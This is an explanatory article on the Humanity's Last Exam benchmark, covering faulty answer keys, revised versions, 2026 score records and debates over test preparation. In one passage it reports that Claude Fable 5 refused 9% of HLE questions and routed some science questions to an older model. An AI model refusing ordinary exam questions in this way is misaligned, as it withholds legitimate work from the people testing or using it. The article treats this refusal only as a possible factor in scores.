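The last row applies FutureHouse's rate for two subjects to the whole exam, which probably exaggerates the problem. At the builders' rate of 15.4%, a model that scores 65% gets about three-quarters of the sound questions right and has fewer than 20 points left to gain, instead of 35.

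Wrong answer keys also shrink the score differences between models. If 15.4% of the keys are wrong, a model that scores 10 percentage points higher than another on the questions with correct keys scores only about 8.5 points higher overall.

Real models match some of the wrong answers in the key, by chance or because they make the same mistake as the question's author. If a model matched 10% of them, a score of 65% would correspond to 75.0% on the sound questions, slightly less than the 76.8% in the table. A score well above the ceiling would most likely mean that the model had been exposed to the answer key, because it could get that score only by matching many wrong answers.

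### Corrections before and after the audit

The builders' first public effort to correct the exam was a bug bounty, which rewarded readers for reporting major mistakes until March 2025. FutureHouse later audited the exam and found errors that remained after the bounty. This is not very surprising, since few readers can check any given specialized answer, and each can check only a few such answers.

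FutureHouse released its own vetted selection of questions, HLE Bio/Chem Gold. It is useful for chemistry and biology, but a score on it can't replace a score on the whole exam.

### HLE-Verified

The most thorough published revision came from Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage check of all 2,500 questions.

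In the first stage, outside specialists judged the problem, the answer and the author's explanation separately. Several leading models also tried each question eight times. Their answers served only as a warning, and experts could re-examine questions that strong models systematically failed. Alibaba's reviewers then made the final decision and accepted 668 questions unchanged.

The second stage dealt with questions that the experts considered flawed but fixable. Two independent teams proposed corrections to each one without changing what it was meant to test. Models could suggest further corrections, and Alibaba's reviewers chose or combined the proposals. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are labeled "uncertain", each with a note on the source of the doubt and the kind of expert who could resolve it.

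More than 668 of the original questions were sound, because many revisions changed only the author's explanation, which plays no part in scoring. Others fixed notation, which accounted for 95% of the wording faults in computer science problems. But when an answer was faulty, the usual reason was that it was wrong, as was the case for 71% of faulty answers in chemistry and 97% in biology and medicine. The revisions covered mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. Questions in the humanities and other fields where answers are harder to verify generally went into the uncertain group.

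Zhai and colleagues then tested models on the text questions in both versions and averaged five runs. They also reported separate scores for the questions whose problem or answer had changed.

| Model | All text questions, original (%) | All text questions, revised (%) | Changed questions, original (%) | Changed questions, revised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
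| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 (high) | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

Alibaba's own Qwen3-Max-Thinking rose from 30.0% to 38.2%. Its two scores on the original questions are identical to those of Claude Opus 4.5, which may be a copying error.

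The six models in the table gained between 8 and 12 points, but their order stayed the same. A launch table based on the original exam would therefore have ranked them correctly but made them all look weaker. It would also have slightly exaggerated Gemini 3 Pro's lead, since the other five models all gained more.

Calibration errors fell too. GPT-5.2's dropped from 45 to 36 on all the text questions and from 63 to 28 on the changed ones. So some of the apparent overconfidence on the original exam was confidence in answers that the revised key accepts. On problems with faulty wording, the models also became more confident after the wording was fixed, by about 2 to 11 points on average.

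The two sets of gains give an estimate of how many questions changed. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the changed questions and 9.95 on the whole text set. If its score on the rest stayed about the same, the changed questions make up 9.95/38.0, or 26%, of the set, roughly 560 questions. This is higher than the builders' 15.4%, but it includes questions that already had the right answer and had their wording corrected.

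Knowing that share makes it possible to estimate each model's accuracy on the other 74%. GPT-5.2 scores about 40% on these unchanged questions, well below its 52.5% on the repaired ones. Grok 4.1 Fast scores 24% on the unchanged questions and 43% on the repaired ones. All six models do better on the repaired questions, although Gemini does so by only about a point.

This pattern is to be expected from the difficulty filter. A question with a correct answer key got into the exam only if it was hard for models, but an easy question could get in if its key was wrong, because correct answers would be marked wrong. Once someone corrects the key, the question is easy again.

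A less flattering explanation is that some of the new answers may simply be the ones models tend to give, since models helped find the faults and suggest the corrections. Experts made the final decisions, but they may find an answer more convincing when several models agree on it. The unchanged questions also include some with uncertain answers, and any that are wrong would lower the scores on the unchanged set. The published totals can't separate these effects.

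One correction is open to dispute. The question concerns speculative decoding, a way to speed up a language model. A small draft model proposes the next tokens, and the larger target model accepts each one with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{P_{\text{target}}}{P_{\text{draft}}}\right)$$

where the two $P$ values are the probabilities that the models assign to the token. As a sanity check, someone uses the same model in both roles, and the question asks what share of the proposals it should accept. The original answer was less than 1. Graphics chips use different calculation routines for drafting and checking, and the tiny rounding differences between them can make the two probabilities unequal. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 1, because the theoretical ratio is 1 for identical models.

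They are right about the theory, but a programmer who ran this sanity check on a real program could well see a rate slightly below 1. The original author may have been testing that practical knowledge. If so, the revision replaced a defensible answer with a more obvious one, and models that give the textbook answer are now marked correct.

Other corrections are much more certain. One original answer placed the cause of a complete oculomotor palsy (paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements) in the reticular formation, a network of cells running through the brainstem. The revised answer is the midbrain, where that nerve begins. In a mathematics question, the official formula was wrong even for small cases that a solver could count directly.

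Some researchers use only the 668 questions that passed unchanged. *ODSA* (2026), a study of methods that spend more computation on each answer, started from this group, removed the questions with images and sampled 50 of the remaining 575. This avoids most of the wrong answer keys, but a score near 50% on 50 questions has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. When two models have similar scores, a sample this small can be less useful for comparing them than a larger set with more errors.

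### HLE-Rolling and HLE-Diamond

The builders have kept the 2,500-question exam fixed and made their corrections in a separate copy called HLE-Rolling. Scale Labs records a version from September 17, 2026, and says the cleaning had been going on for the past year, or since around September 2025. The corrections come from internal checks, outside experts and community reports. HLE-Rolling is meant to give researchers a version to switch to once leading models reach the noise ceiling of the original.

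The builders also replaced some easy questions in HLE-Rolling with harder ones from the private held-out set. Corrected answer keys should raise a model's score and harder questions should lower it, so the change in score between versions doesn't show how many errors the builders fixed. If "harder" means that current models fail a question, the replacements are more likely than average to have wrong keys, unless experts have checked them. Once a held-out question is public, it can no longer help detect overfitting.

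Artificial Analysis (2026) has adopted HLE-Diamond for its index and describes it as a refined 1,000-question version of the exam from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Unlike the original, it is split evenly between reasoning and knowledge questions, so testers can report a score for each rather than only a single score. The announcement gives no error rate or selection method. Because HLE-Diamond has fewer questions, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about three points, compared with about two on the full exam.

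Comparing one model's scores on the two versions would hint at what changed. For example, if a model scored 59% on the original exam, simply dropping the 15.4% of questions with disputed keys should raise its score to about 70%. If it scored only 60% on HLE-Diamond, either many wrong keys would remain or the chosen questions would be harder for that model than the average sound question in the original. The new balance between knowledge and reasoning questions could explain some of the difficulty, because the leading models did worse on the knowledge half than on the reasoning half in tests by Artificial Analysis.

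## Scores above 50% and replacement in a leading index (2026)

At the start of 2026, Zoom's system held the HLE record with 53.0%, using tools. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 74.2%, also with tools. In between, *Nature* published the exam with scores from much weaker models, and Artificial Analysis replaced HLE in its index with a revised version, HLE-Diamond.

### The record with tools

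In the table below, the with-tools scores up to July come from Zoom's list of developers' own results on the full exam. GPT-6 Astra's score comes from OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, and the scores for Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 come from Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Date (2026) | Model or system | No tools (%) | With tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 27 | Kimi K2.5 | – | 50.2 |
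| February 5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 53.1 |
| February 10 | Poetiq Meta-System | – | 55.0 |
| February 12 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 48.4 | 53.4 |
| February 19 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4 | 51.4 |
| March 5 | GPT-5.4 Pro | – | 58.7 |
| April 7 | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 |
| May 28 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 |
| June 9 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 59.0 | 64.5 |
| July 14 | Kimi K3 | – | 56.0 |
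| September | GPT-6 Astra | – | 57.2 |
| By October 27 | Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 67.7 |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 74.2 |

Some of these records were set by very small margins. Opus 4.6 beat Zoom's system by 0.1 points, or two or three questions, and held the record for five days. Mythos Preview's six-point lead over GPT-5.4 Pro was far too large to be sampling error.

According to a summary of its system card, Anthropic's Mythos Preview could search, read web pages and run code, using up to 3 million tokens in total. The setup condensed the model's working notes every 50,000 tokens so that it could continue. Anthropic blocked pages known to discuss HLE, had Claude Opus 4.6 check every transcript for signs of a leaked answer, and marked confirmed cases wrong. These precautions are much stronger than blocking a single website. Opus 4.6 also graded the answers, whereas the exam's builders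 use o3-mini, so the score isn't strictly comparable with theirs.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 56.0% on the full exam, the highest score on Zoom's July list among models that anyone can download. OpenAI had passed that score four months earlier.

### *Nature* and the headlines

*Nature* published the exam paper on January 29, 2026. The paper's main scores came from 2024 models such as GPT-4o and o1, none of which reached 10%. Two days before publication, Moonshot had reported a score of 50.2% for Kimi K2.5.

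The low scores were still a useful record of where models stood when the exam came out, but readers who first saw HLE in the journal could easily take them for current results. Riemer and Peter's headline that year, *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, matched the paper's scores much better than those in the latest launch posts. The headline was easier to defend for models without tools, whose best score in the 2025 launches was 41.0%. But the exam has no pass mark, so "failing" could only mean falling short of a standard the writer had in mind.

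Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reported that the highest score as of February 12 was 48.4%, which Gemini 3 Deep Think achieved without tools. With tools, Google had reported 53.4% for the same model, and Opus 4.6 and Poetiq's system had already passed 50%. The headline suggested that acing the exam might be one of the first signs of artificial general intelligence, a conclusion the exam's builders had warned against.

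According to the article, human experts score around 90% in their own fields. This is hard to reconcile with the builders' estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the official answers, which would limit a typical expert to about 85%.

### Scores without tools and calibration error

No-tools scores also rose quickly. Mythos Preview reached 56.8% in April, almost 16 points above the best launch score of 2025. *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5*, a post by the data-labeling company Labellerr, gives 59.0% for Anthropic's two June models. Less than two weeks earlier, The Decoder's *Anthropic ships Claude Opus 4.8* had called that model's 49.8% the highest score in the field, but Mythos Preview had already beaten it, and Opus 4.8 led only the models in Anthropic's comparison (Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro).

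Independent no-tools scores were lower for some of these models. The top model on the benchmark builders' leaderboard, run by Scale Labs, scored 54.80%, and Artificial Analysis measured 53% for Fable 5.

Calibration error has fallen since the exam's release. On the Scale Labs board, the 22 models with accuracy below 9% have calibration errors between 69 and 89. Eleven of the twelve most accurate models have a listed calibration error. Their errors range from 20 to 57, with a median of 47, and the leader's error is 39.

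Higher accuracy explains part of this fall in calibration error, and possibly all of it for some models. A model that gives 93% confidence on every question, which was o1's average, has a calibration error of 85 at 8% accuracy. If its accuracy rises to 55% and its confidence stays at 93%, the error drops to 38, even though its confidence is still the same for right and wrong answers.

A model's average confidence can exceed its accuracy by no more than roughly its calibration error. The leader could therefore average up to about 94% confidence, so it may be as confident as o1 was. The second-place model has 46.50% accuracy and a calibration error of 20, so its average confidence is at most about 67%, which is lower than that of the early models. The third-place model has almost the same accuracy but a calibration error of 51, so its average confidence could be up to 97%.

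Other tests suggest that leading models still guess often. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, includes a hallucination rate, which measures how readily a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol.

### Why the record barely moved for six months

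The record score with tools rose nearly 12 points between the end of December and April 7, to 64.7%, and only three more by late October, to 67.7%.

Wrong answers in the key can't explain why models stopped at 65%. The builders' estimate of the error rate implies a maximum score of about 85%, and Fable 5.2 later reached 74.2% on the same exam.

Fable 5.2's score also suggests that the error rate for the whole exam is probably lower than FutureHouse's 29%, unless the model had seen some of the official answers. At 29%, Fable 5.2 would have had to match at least 80 wrong answers to score 74.2%, even if it got every sound question right.

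Anthropic's safeguards are another possible cause. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards that can pass sensitive questions, including some in biology and chemistry, to the older Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded this in about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly on scientific questions from tests such as HLE. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the HLE questions.

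How much the refusals lower Fable 5's score depends on what happens to the refused questions. If Opus 4.8 answers them, the loss is small: about 0.6 points, which is 9% of the 6.6-point gap between the two models' scores with tools. Even if the gap were twice as large on the refused questions, the loss would be about 1.2 points. If the tester counts every refusal as wrong, the loss is 9% of 64.5, or 5.8 points.

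Anthropic reported a single score, 64.5%, for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If it tested Mythos, Fable's extra protections had no effect on that score. OpenAI later listed Fable 5 at 63.8%, which is 0.7 points lower. The fallback to Opus 4.8 would lower the score by about that much, though the match may be a coincidence. Fable 5.2 then set its record with safeguards on, so the safeguards were probably not the main reason for the plateau.

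A better explanation is that Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead in April. A chart of record scores alone would not show that Anthropic's Opus models kept improving throughout the period, from 54.7% for Opus 4.7 to 57.9% for Opus 4.8, 63.6% for Opus 5 (in OpenAI's table) and 67.7% for Opus 5.5. They took about six months to catch up with Mythos Preview's score.

OpenAI's scores are flatter. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 58.7% in March, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 57.2% in April, and GPT-6 Astra also scored 57.2% in September. The Pro versions use more computation per question, so it is fairer to compare GPT-6 Astra with the ordinary GPT-5.5, which scored 52.2%. That is a gain of five points in five months. OpenAI's models were improving fast on work that HLE hardly measures. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests whether an agent can carry out scientific research tasks on a computer, OpenAI's score rose from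 22.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 64.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

Tools may also have added less as models learned more, since a model gains nothing by looking up a fact it already knows. Tools raised scores by 7.9 points for Mythos Preview and by 5.5 points for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

### HLE in the autumn launch tables

Companies still published HLE scores in the autumn of 2026, but they featured them less. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra's score in the last row of a table of academic tests, where three Claude models scored higher. The row has no score for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model. The opening of OpenAI's post gives other results: 98% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. OpenAI says Astra "saturates" all three.

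Anthropic kept HLE in its table for Fable 5.2, listing it thirteenth of fourteen tests under the label "Multidisciplinary reasoning". The first is FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test in which graders decide whether a software project's maintainer would accept the model's changes. Fable 5.2 has the highest HLE score in the table, 6.5 points above Opus 5.5 and 8.6 above Fable 5.1.

Anthropic's table has scores for Gemini 4 Carbon, one of Google's newest models, on seven tests but a dash for HLE. The dash suggests that Google had not published a with-tools score for the model, which would be a big change from Gemini 3 Pro, whose launch table had HLE in the first row. It could also mean that Anthropic didn't consider Google's score comparable.

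OpenAI stressed office work, science and cost when it released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes the model as "a new standard for professional work". The tests in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) include Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of legal assignments and Agents' Last Exam, which measures professional work that takes many steps. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, at 5% of the cost.

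Both companies also promoted work that has no answer key. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions in its opening paragraphs two solved problems in black hole physics and three electronic devices that the model designed from scratch. OpenAI's post on GPT-6 Astra includes a new result that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. A solved research problem is better evidence of research ability than any exam score, but it is much harder to compare between companies because each chooses its own problems.

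### The change of October 27

Artificial Analysis combines several tests into its Intelligence Index, which many people use to compare models. Version 5 of the index, released on October 27, 2026, replaced HLE with HLE-Diamond, the 1,000-question version from the same builders. The original HLE, which had been public for 21 months, joined a list of legacy tests that includes GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025 and a harder version of MMLU.

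HLE wasn't saturated when Artificial Analysis replaced it in the index. The best scores without tools were around 60%. Artificial Analysis listed the change as an upgrade, whereas it removed three other tests without a direct successor.

HLE-Diamond counts for 10% of the index, so a ten-point lead on it is worth one point overall. Models get one attempt at each question, without tools, and another AI model checks their answers. Most of the other tests in the index now let models use tools. HLE-Diamond is also public, while 60% of the index comes from tests with private questions or answers. The index rewards admitting ignorance separately, with 5% for avoiding hallucinations on AA-Omniscience.

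The first results differ from the launch tables in more than the size of the scores.

| Model | HLE-Diamond, no tools (%) | Reasoning half (%) | Knowledge half (%) | Original HLE, with tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68 | 78 | 58 | 67.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64 | 78 | 50 | 57.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60 | – | – | 65.6 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 37 | – | – | – |

Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6 Astra comes entirely from the knowledge questions. Its eight-point lead on those 500 questions is larger than sampling error, while its overall lead of four points is just within it. The four-point lead adds 0.4 of a point to Opus 5.5's index score, which is 58, compared with 57 for GPT-6 Astra.

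GPT-6 Astra is ahead of Fable 5.1 on HLE-Diamond but far behind it on the original with tools. It also scored higher on HLE-Diamond without tools than on the original with them. Cleaner answer keys could account for much of that difference, since 57.2% on an exam with 15.4% wrong keys corresponds to about 68% on the questions with correct keys. The same correction should have helped Fable 5.1, which Artificial Analysis had measured at 59.1% on the original without tools, but it scored only about a point higher on HLE-Diamond. The new selection of questions may suit it less well, or the safeguards may have affected it more, but the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

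Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had not yet released, was 31 points behind Opus 5.5. That gap accounts for about three of the 12 points between them in the index. With tools, Moonshot's models had been much closer to the leaders, and in July Kimi K3 was less than nine points behind the record on the original exam. The models and exam versions differ, but one likely reason for the smaller gap is that search supplies facts a model doesn't know.

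Opus 5.5 held first place for at most three weeks. By November 17, Fable 5.2 led HLE-Diamond, with GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to Artificial Analysis.

### Humanity's First Exam

On November 24, Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of 544 easy prompts, some with images. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) argue in the paper that hard benchmarks measure the best a model can do and hide how often it fails at simple things. In one prompt, the model sees several coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

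The prompts come in families of four closely related versions, and the researchers gave each one to the models repeatedly. The best five of the 18 models tested got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. On the strictest measure, which requires a model to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and related prompts, those five averaged 85.8%.

Small error rates add up quickly under such a rule. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). That matters to a business that wants to automate a simple task and run it thousands of times a day. HLE scores come from a single attempt at each question, so they don't measure whether a model would get the same questions right again.

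Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text.

The new test also has a difficulty filter, though a much milder one than HLE's. A prompt qualified only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. The failure rates are therefore probably higher than they would be on randomly chosen easy questions. Kelly and colleagues made about a fifth of the prompts public and kept the rest private.

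## Does the exam give developers a prestige target?

Launch announcements feature HLE scores, which gives AI companies a reason to pursue high ones. Some critics conclude that developers prepare their models for the exam, so scores rise faster than ability. Others conclude that a famous hard test helps developers build more capable models sooner. That would be awkward for the Center for AI Safety, which exists to reduce the risks from such models.

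People often make both complaints at once, but the two depend on nearly opposite facts, because preparation that helps only on the exam doesn't bring powerful AI any closer.

### The charge of test preparation

Riemer and Peter wrote in January 2026 that developers optimize their models for leaderboards and are "essentially cramming for the exam". They argued that a student who studies for a test comes to understand the subject, while a model only gets better at that test. They pointed to the rise in leaderboard scores, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 38.3%, GPT-5 at 25.3% and Grok 4 at 24.5%. Scores would also have risen if the models had become more capable, so the rise alone can't show cramming. To show it, one would need evidence that models improved more on HLE than on similar questions they had not prepared for.

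Similar complaints appeared soon after the exam's release. AIM Research's *What is Humanity's Last Exam* quotes Patrick Schwab, a senior director of AI, who warned that published benchmarks "become a target for optimization" and that it is hard to tell useful gains from overfitting. Lee Geyer, a health care analytics adviser, inferred from the steep rise in scores after the exam's release that "the models are being updated to include those problems".

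Geyer's argument from timing is weak. HLE scores could only rise after the release, because there were none before it. OpenAI's research agent also reached 26.6% ten days after the questions became public. OpenAI could have added the questions to its training in that time, but building the agent on a version of o3 and training it on browsing tasks must have taken longer.

### The charge of acceleration

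The second complaint comes mostly from people who worry about AI risk. In *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?* ("EV" stands for expected value), Charlie_Guthmann (2026) asked users of the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, whether measuring AI capabilities does more good than harm. The post lists better forecasts and earlier warnings among the benefits, and faster AI development among the harms.

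A commenter, MichaelDickens, called faster development the biggest downside by far and said benchmarks could cause it by making progress more visible, which attracts investment, and by helping companies learn how to build more powerful systems. Another commenter, NickLaing, added that clear targets intensify the race to be at the top.

Charlie Steiner raised a similar doubt in *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain the basic idea…*, a question on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. He could see how a benchmark would help someone building an AI that does machine-learning research by showing where to improve, but he was less sure what a legislator would do with it.

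Both threads are about capability benchmarks in general, not HLE in particular. The concern about developers learning where to improve fits HLE less well than it fits coding benchmarks. A failed coding task can show an engineer a specific weakness in an agent, such as losing track of a long job, while a wrong answer to an HLE question about a hummingbird's tendons mostly shows that the model didn't know the fact. The concerns about prestige and investment fit HLE much better, because its name and low first scores made it easy to publicize.

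### How the two charges pull apart

Suppose a developer works on HLE and raises its model's score by $G$ points. A share $s$ of the gain helps only on the exam, and the rest reflects ability that is useful elsewhere. The developer would have achieved a share $c$ of that useful part just as soon if HLE had never existed. The part of the gain that counts as acceleration is then

$$G\,(1-s)\,(1-c)$$

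If the gain is 20 points, half of it is specific to the exam ($s = 0.5$), and 80% of the useful part would have come anyway ($c = 0.8$), the acceleration is 20 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 2 points. If 90% of the gain is specific to the exam, the acceleration falls to 0.4 points. The charge of test preparation requires a high $s$, while the charge of acceleration requires both $s$ and $c$ to be low. Measuring $s$ would help test both charges, and measuring $c$ would help test the second, but nobody has measured either share for HLE.

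Investment is an exception, because an investor who sees a record score may not know how much of it comes from test preparation. Even a gain that comes only from test preparation can therefore bring in money for computing power and staff. In that case, both charges could be true. The effect would last only as long as investors took the score at face value, and HLE would be just one of many things that influenced them.

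### Research groups that aimed at HLE

Some researchers have openly made HLE a goal. The full title of *SciMaster*, a July 2025 paper by Chai, Tang and colleagues, ends with the question "Can We Lead on Humanity's Last Exam?" The team, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company DP Technology, wanted to build AI agents for science and set out to prove the basic design by leading on HLE. They reported a score of 32.1%.

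The team used DeepSeek-R1, which normally doesn't use tools, rather than training a new model. They inserted first-person statements at the start of the model's reasoning, such as one that it could answer well by using outside resources. They also instructed it to write Python code whenever it needed to search or calculate. A program ran the code and added the results to the model's context, and the model then continued reasoning.

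The full system puts each question through four stages. Five copies of the agent propose solutions, and five more look for mistakes and correct them. Another five each read all the corrected solutions and write a new one, and a final copy picks the best. That makes 16 runs per question, each of which can include several searches.

Web search, Python and a procedure for comparing solutions could help with any hard question that has a definite answer, and none of them depends on the content of HLE. The paper is good evidence that HLE served as a target, but it doesn't show cramming in Riemer and Peter's sense.

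The work by Chai and colleagues is better evidence for acceleration, at least on a small scale. They released their system openly and expected its lessons to guide later training. They also describe strong HLE performance as "highly indicative" of an agent's aptitude for advanced research, although the exam's builders had warned that a high score alone would not show that a model can do research on its own. But the team's larger goal was to build agents for science, and it could have pursued that goal with another test.

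The team's comparison with its rivals was also inexact. The team used 2,518 text questions, more than the current exam has in total, so they came from an earlier version. OpenAI's 26.6%, one of the scores the team claimed to beat, was on a set that included questions with images.

A second paper, *AgentFrontier* (2025), is closer to what critics have in mind. In it, Chen, Qiao and colleagues describe a system at Alibaba that automatically generates difficult training questions. They call expert-written exams such as HLE invaluable but too expensive to produce at scale, and give that as a reason to automate the work.

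The system starts with a million public documents, which a language model cleans and condenses into short passages. It finds three passages on related themes and writes a question that draws on all of them. An agent with search tools and Python then makes the question harder over several rounds. In one example, a biomedical question became a diagnostic problem and then a practical calculation.

A filter follows, much like HLE's. A model without tools tries the question, and if it succeeds, the question goes into a pool of general training material. If it fails, a stronger agent with tools gets three attempts. The system keeps the question for advanced training if at least one attempt matches the answer. If the agent's chance of success on each attempt is $p$, the chance of keeping the question is

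$$1-(1-p)^3$$

A question the agent can answer half the time has an 87.5% chance of passing in three attempts, compared with 27% for one it can answer a tenth of the time. If all three attempts fail, the question goes to human experts because it may be flawed. For HLE, human reviewers also assessed the questions that models had failed, but no stronger solver had to reach the official answer first.

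The researchers trained a small Qwen model on 50 billion tokens of general material and 12,000 worked solutions to the harder questions. It scored 28.6% on HLE's text questions, slightly more than OpenAI's much larger agent had scored on the full exam in February.

Chen and colleagues also report gains on other tests, which matters for the charge of test preparation. They claim the best results on R-Bench, which has 1,093 graduate-level multiple-choice questions, and on a set of 100 science questions in Chinese. They also claim the best results on their own test, but this is weaker evidence because the system that wrote the training questions also wrote the test, although from different documents.

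Training on questions like those in HLE therefore seems to have improved more than just the HLE score. This counts against Riemer and Peter's claim that optimizing a model for a test only makes it better at that test. But all four tests consist of academic questions with short, checkable answers, so the results don't show that the model became more useful for writing a report or running an experiment.

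The evidence is less direct for the largest developers. Before launching Grok 4, xAI expanded its training problems to many more subjects, and it charted the model's HLE accuracy against the computing power used. xAI therefore used HLE to measure its model, which is part of the charge that the exam speeds up AI development. But xAI may not have chosen its training problems to resemble the exam, since a company that wanted a generally better model would also have added subjects.

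### Looking for memorized answers

The crudest form of test preparation is memorizing the answers. Errors in HLE's answer key happen to provide a way to check for this, because a model that has memorized the key will repeat them, while one that works out the answers usually won't.

Zhai and colleagues' revision of the exam allows a check for memorization. On the text questions whose wording or answer they changed, GPT-5.2 matched the original key only 14.4% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 20.0%. If GPT-5.2 had memorized 30% of the key and always gave the memorized answers, it should have scored about 30% on the original versions of these questions. Its actual score suggests it memorized a much smaller share, and it probably produced some of the matching answers without memorization, on questions where only the wording had changed.

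The reviewers could re-examine questions that strong models systematically failed, so the revision was less likely to catch a wrong answer that the models had memorized. A model might also reject a memorized answer when its own reasoning contradicts it. The results make wholesale memorization unlikely for the models tested, but they can't rule out that memorization raised scores by a few points, and they don't cover models released since.

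The exam's builders can run a better check with their private questions, which Phan and colleagues describe as equal in quality and difficulty to the public ones. A model that does much better on the public questions than on the private ones has probably learned something specific to the public set.

Even a fairly small private set could reveal a large problem. Suppose it has 500 questions, and a model with no special preparation would score about 60% on both sets. By the usual approximation, the difference between the two scores would have a 95% margin of

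$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{2500}+\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{500}} \approx 0.047$$

or 4.7 points. A ten-point advantage on the public questions would therefore be very hard to explain by chance.

According to the leaderboard page, the builders do not currently report any results on the private set, so the most direct test of memorization remains unpublished more than a year and a half after the exam's release. Testing has a drawback, because the builders would have to send the private questions to the servers of the companies whose models they are checking. But publishing even one comparison of public and private scores for a few leading models would give critics and defenders firmer evidence to argue about.

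Comparing scores on the public and private sets would still miss some kinds of preparation. A developer could train its model on thousands of new HLE-style questions, which would raise its scores on both sets. Only other kinds of tests can show whether that training improved anything else.

### Fast progress without cramming

The difficulty filter can also make scores rise faster than ability. *What does your benchmark actually measure?* describes a benchmark whose creator removes every question a model got right, so that model scores 0%. If a new model is right 70% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to the first model's, it scores 70% on the remaining questions, even if it is no better than the first model overall.

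In practice, models tend to fail the same questions. Suppose that two models each get 700 of 1,000 questions right, and the benchmark's creator keeps only the 300 that the first model failed. If the second model also fails 240 of those, it scores 20% and the first scores 0%. The second model still leads by 20 points, even though it is no more capable and was not prepared for the benchmark.

DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking came out after the original deadline for questions and still scored below 10% in the first HLE results, so being new to the questions was evidently worth less than ten percentage points at that stage. Later models with different weaknesses may have gained somewhat more from it, but it can't account for the rise to 59.0% without tools by June 2026.

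Progress on other tests over the same period also suggests that most of the rise was real. Early in 2025, AIM Research described a score of 32% on FrontierMath as modest progress. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest part of that benchmark. FrontierMath's questions are mostly private, so models couldn't learn most of the answers from the web, though OpenAI had exclusive access to many of the questions. ARC-AGI tests models on visual puzzles that have little in common with HLE. In 2024, o1 scored about 21% on one version of it, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on a later version.

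A point on one of these tests is not equivalent to a point on another, because the tests differ too much in difficulty and scoring. But the results do rule out the simplest version of the charge, that models learned to pass HLE while improving little at anything else.

In 2026, OpenAI's HLE score with tools rose by only five points between the ordinary GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, while its score on Terminal-Bench-Science almost tripled. This suggests that HLE was not OpenAI's main target in those months.

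Calibration is the best evidence for selective improvement. Companies advertise accuracy on HLE but leave out calibration error, and the leading models are still often overconfident. Guessing can also raise accuracy, so a developer who cared only about the launch-table score would have no reason to teach a model to admit that it doesn't know. This fits the idea that HLE is a prestige target, but overconfidence was already common before HLE, so the exam can hardly be its main cause.

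### Hard questions and useful work

Another criticism would hold even if nobody prepared for the exam. *A Human-Centered Critique of the Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* questions whether anyone needs a "superhuman test-taker". Its example is a job candidate who could answer most of the exam without searching the web. That person might be a strong applicant for work as a financial analyst, software engineer or physics tutor, but even those jobs require communication and dealing with poorly defined problems. An employer would learn much less from the exam about someone who wanted to write fiction or work in customer service.

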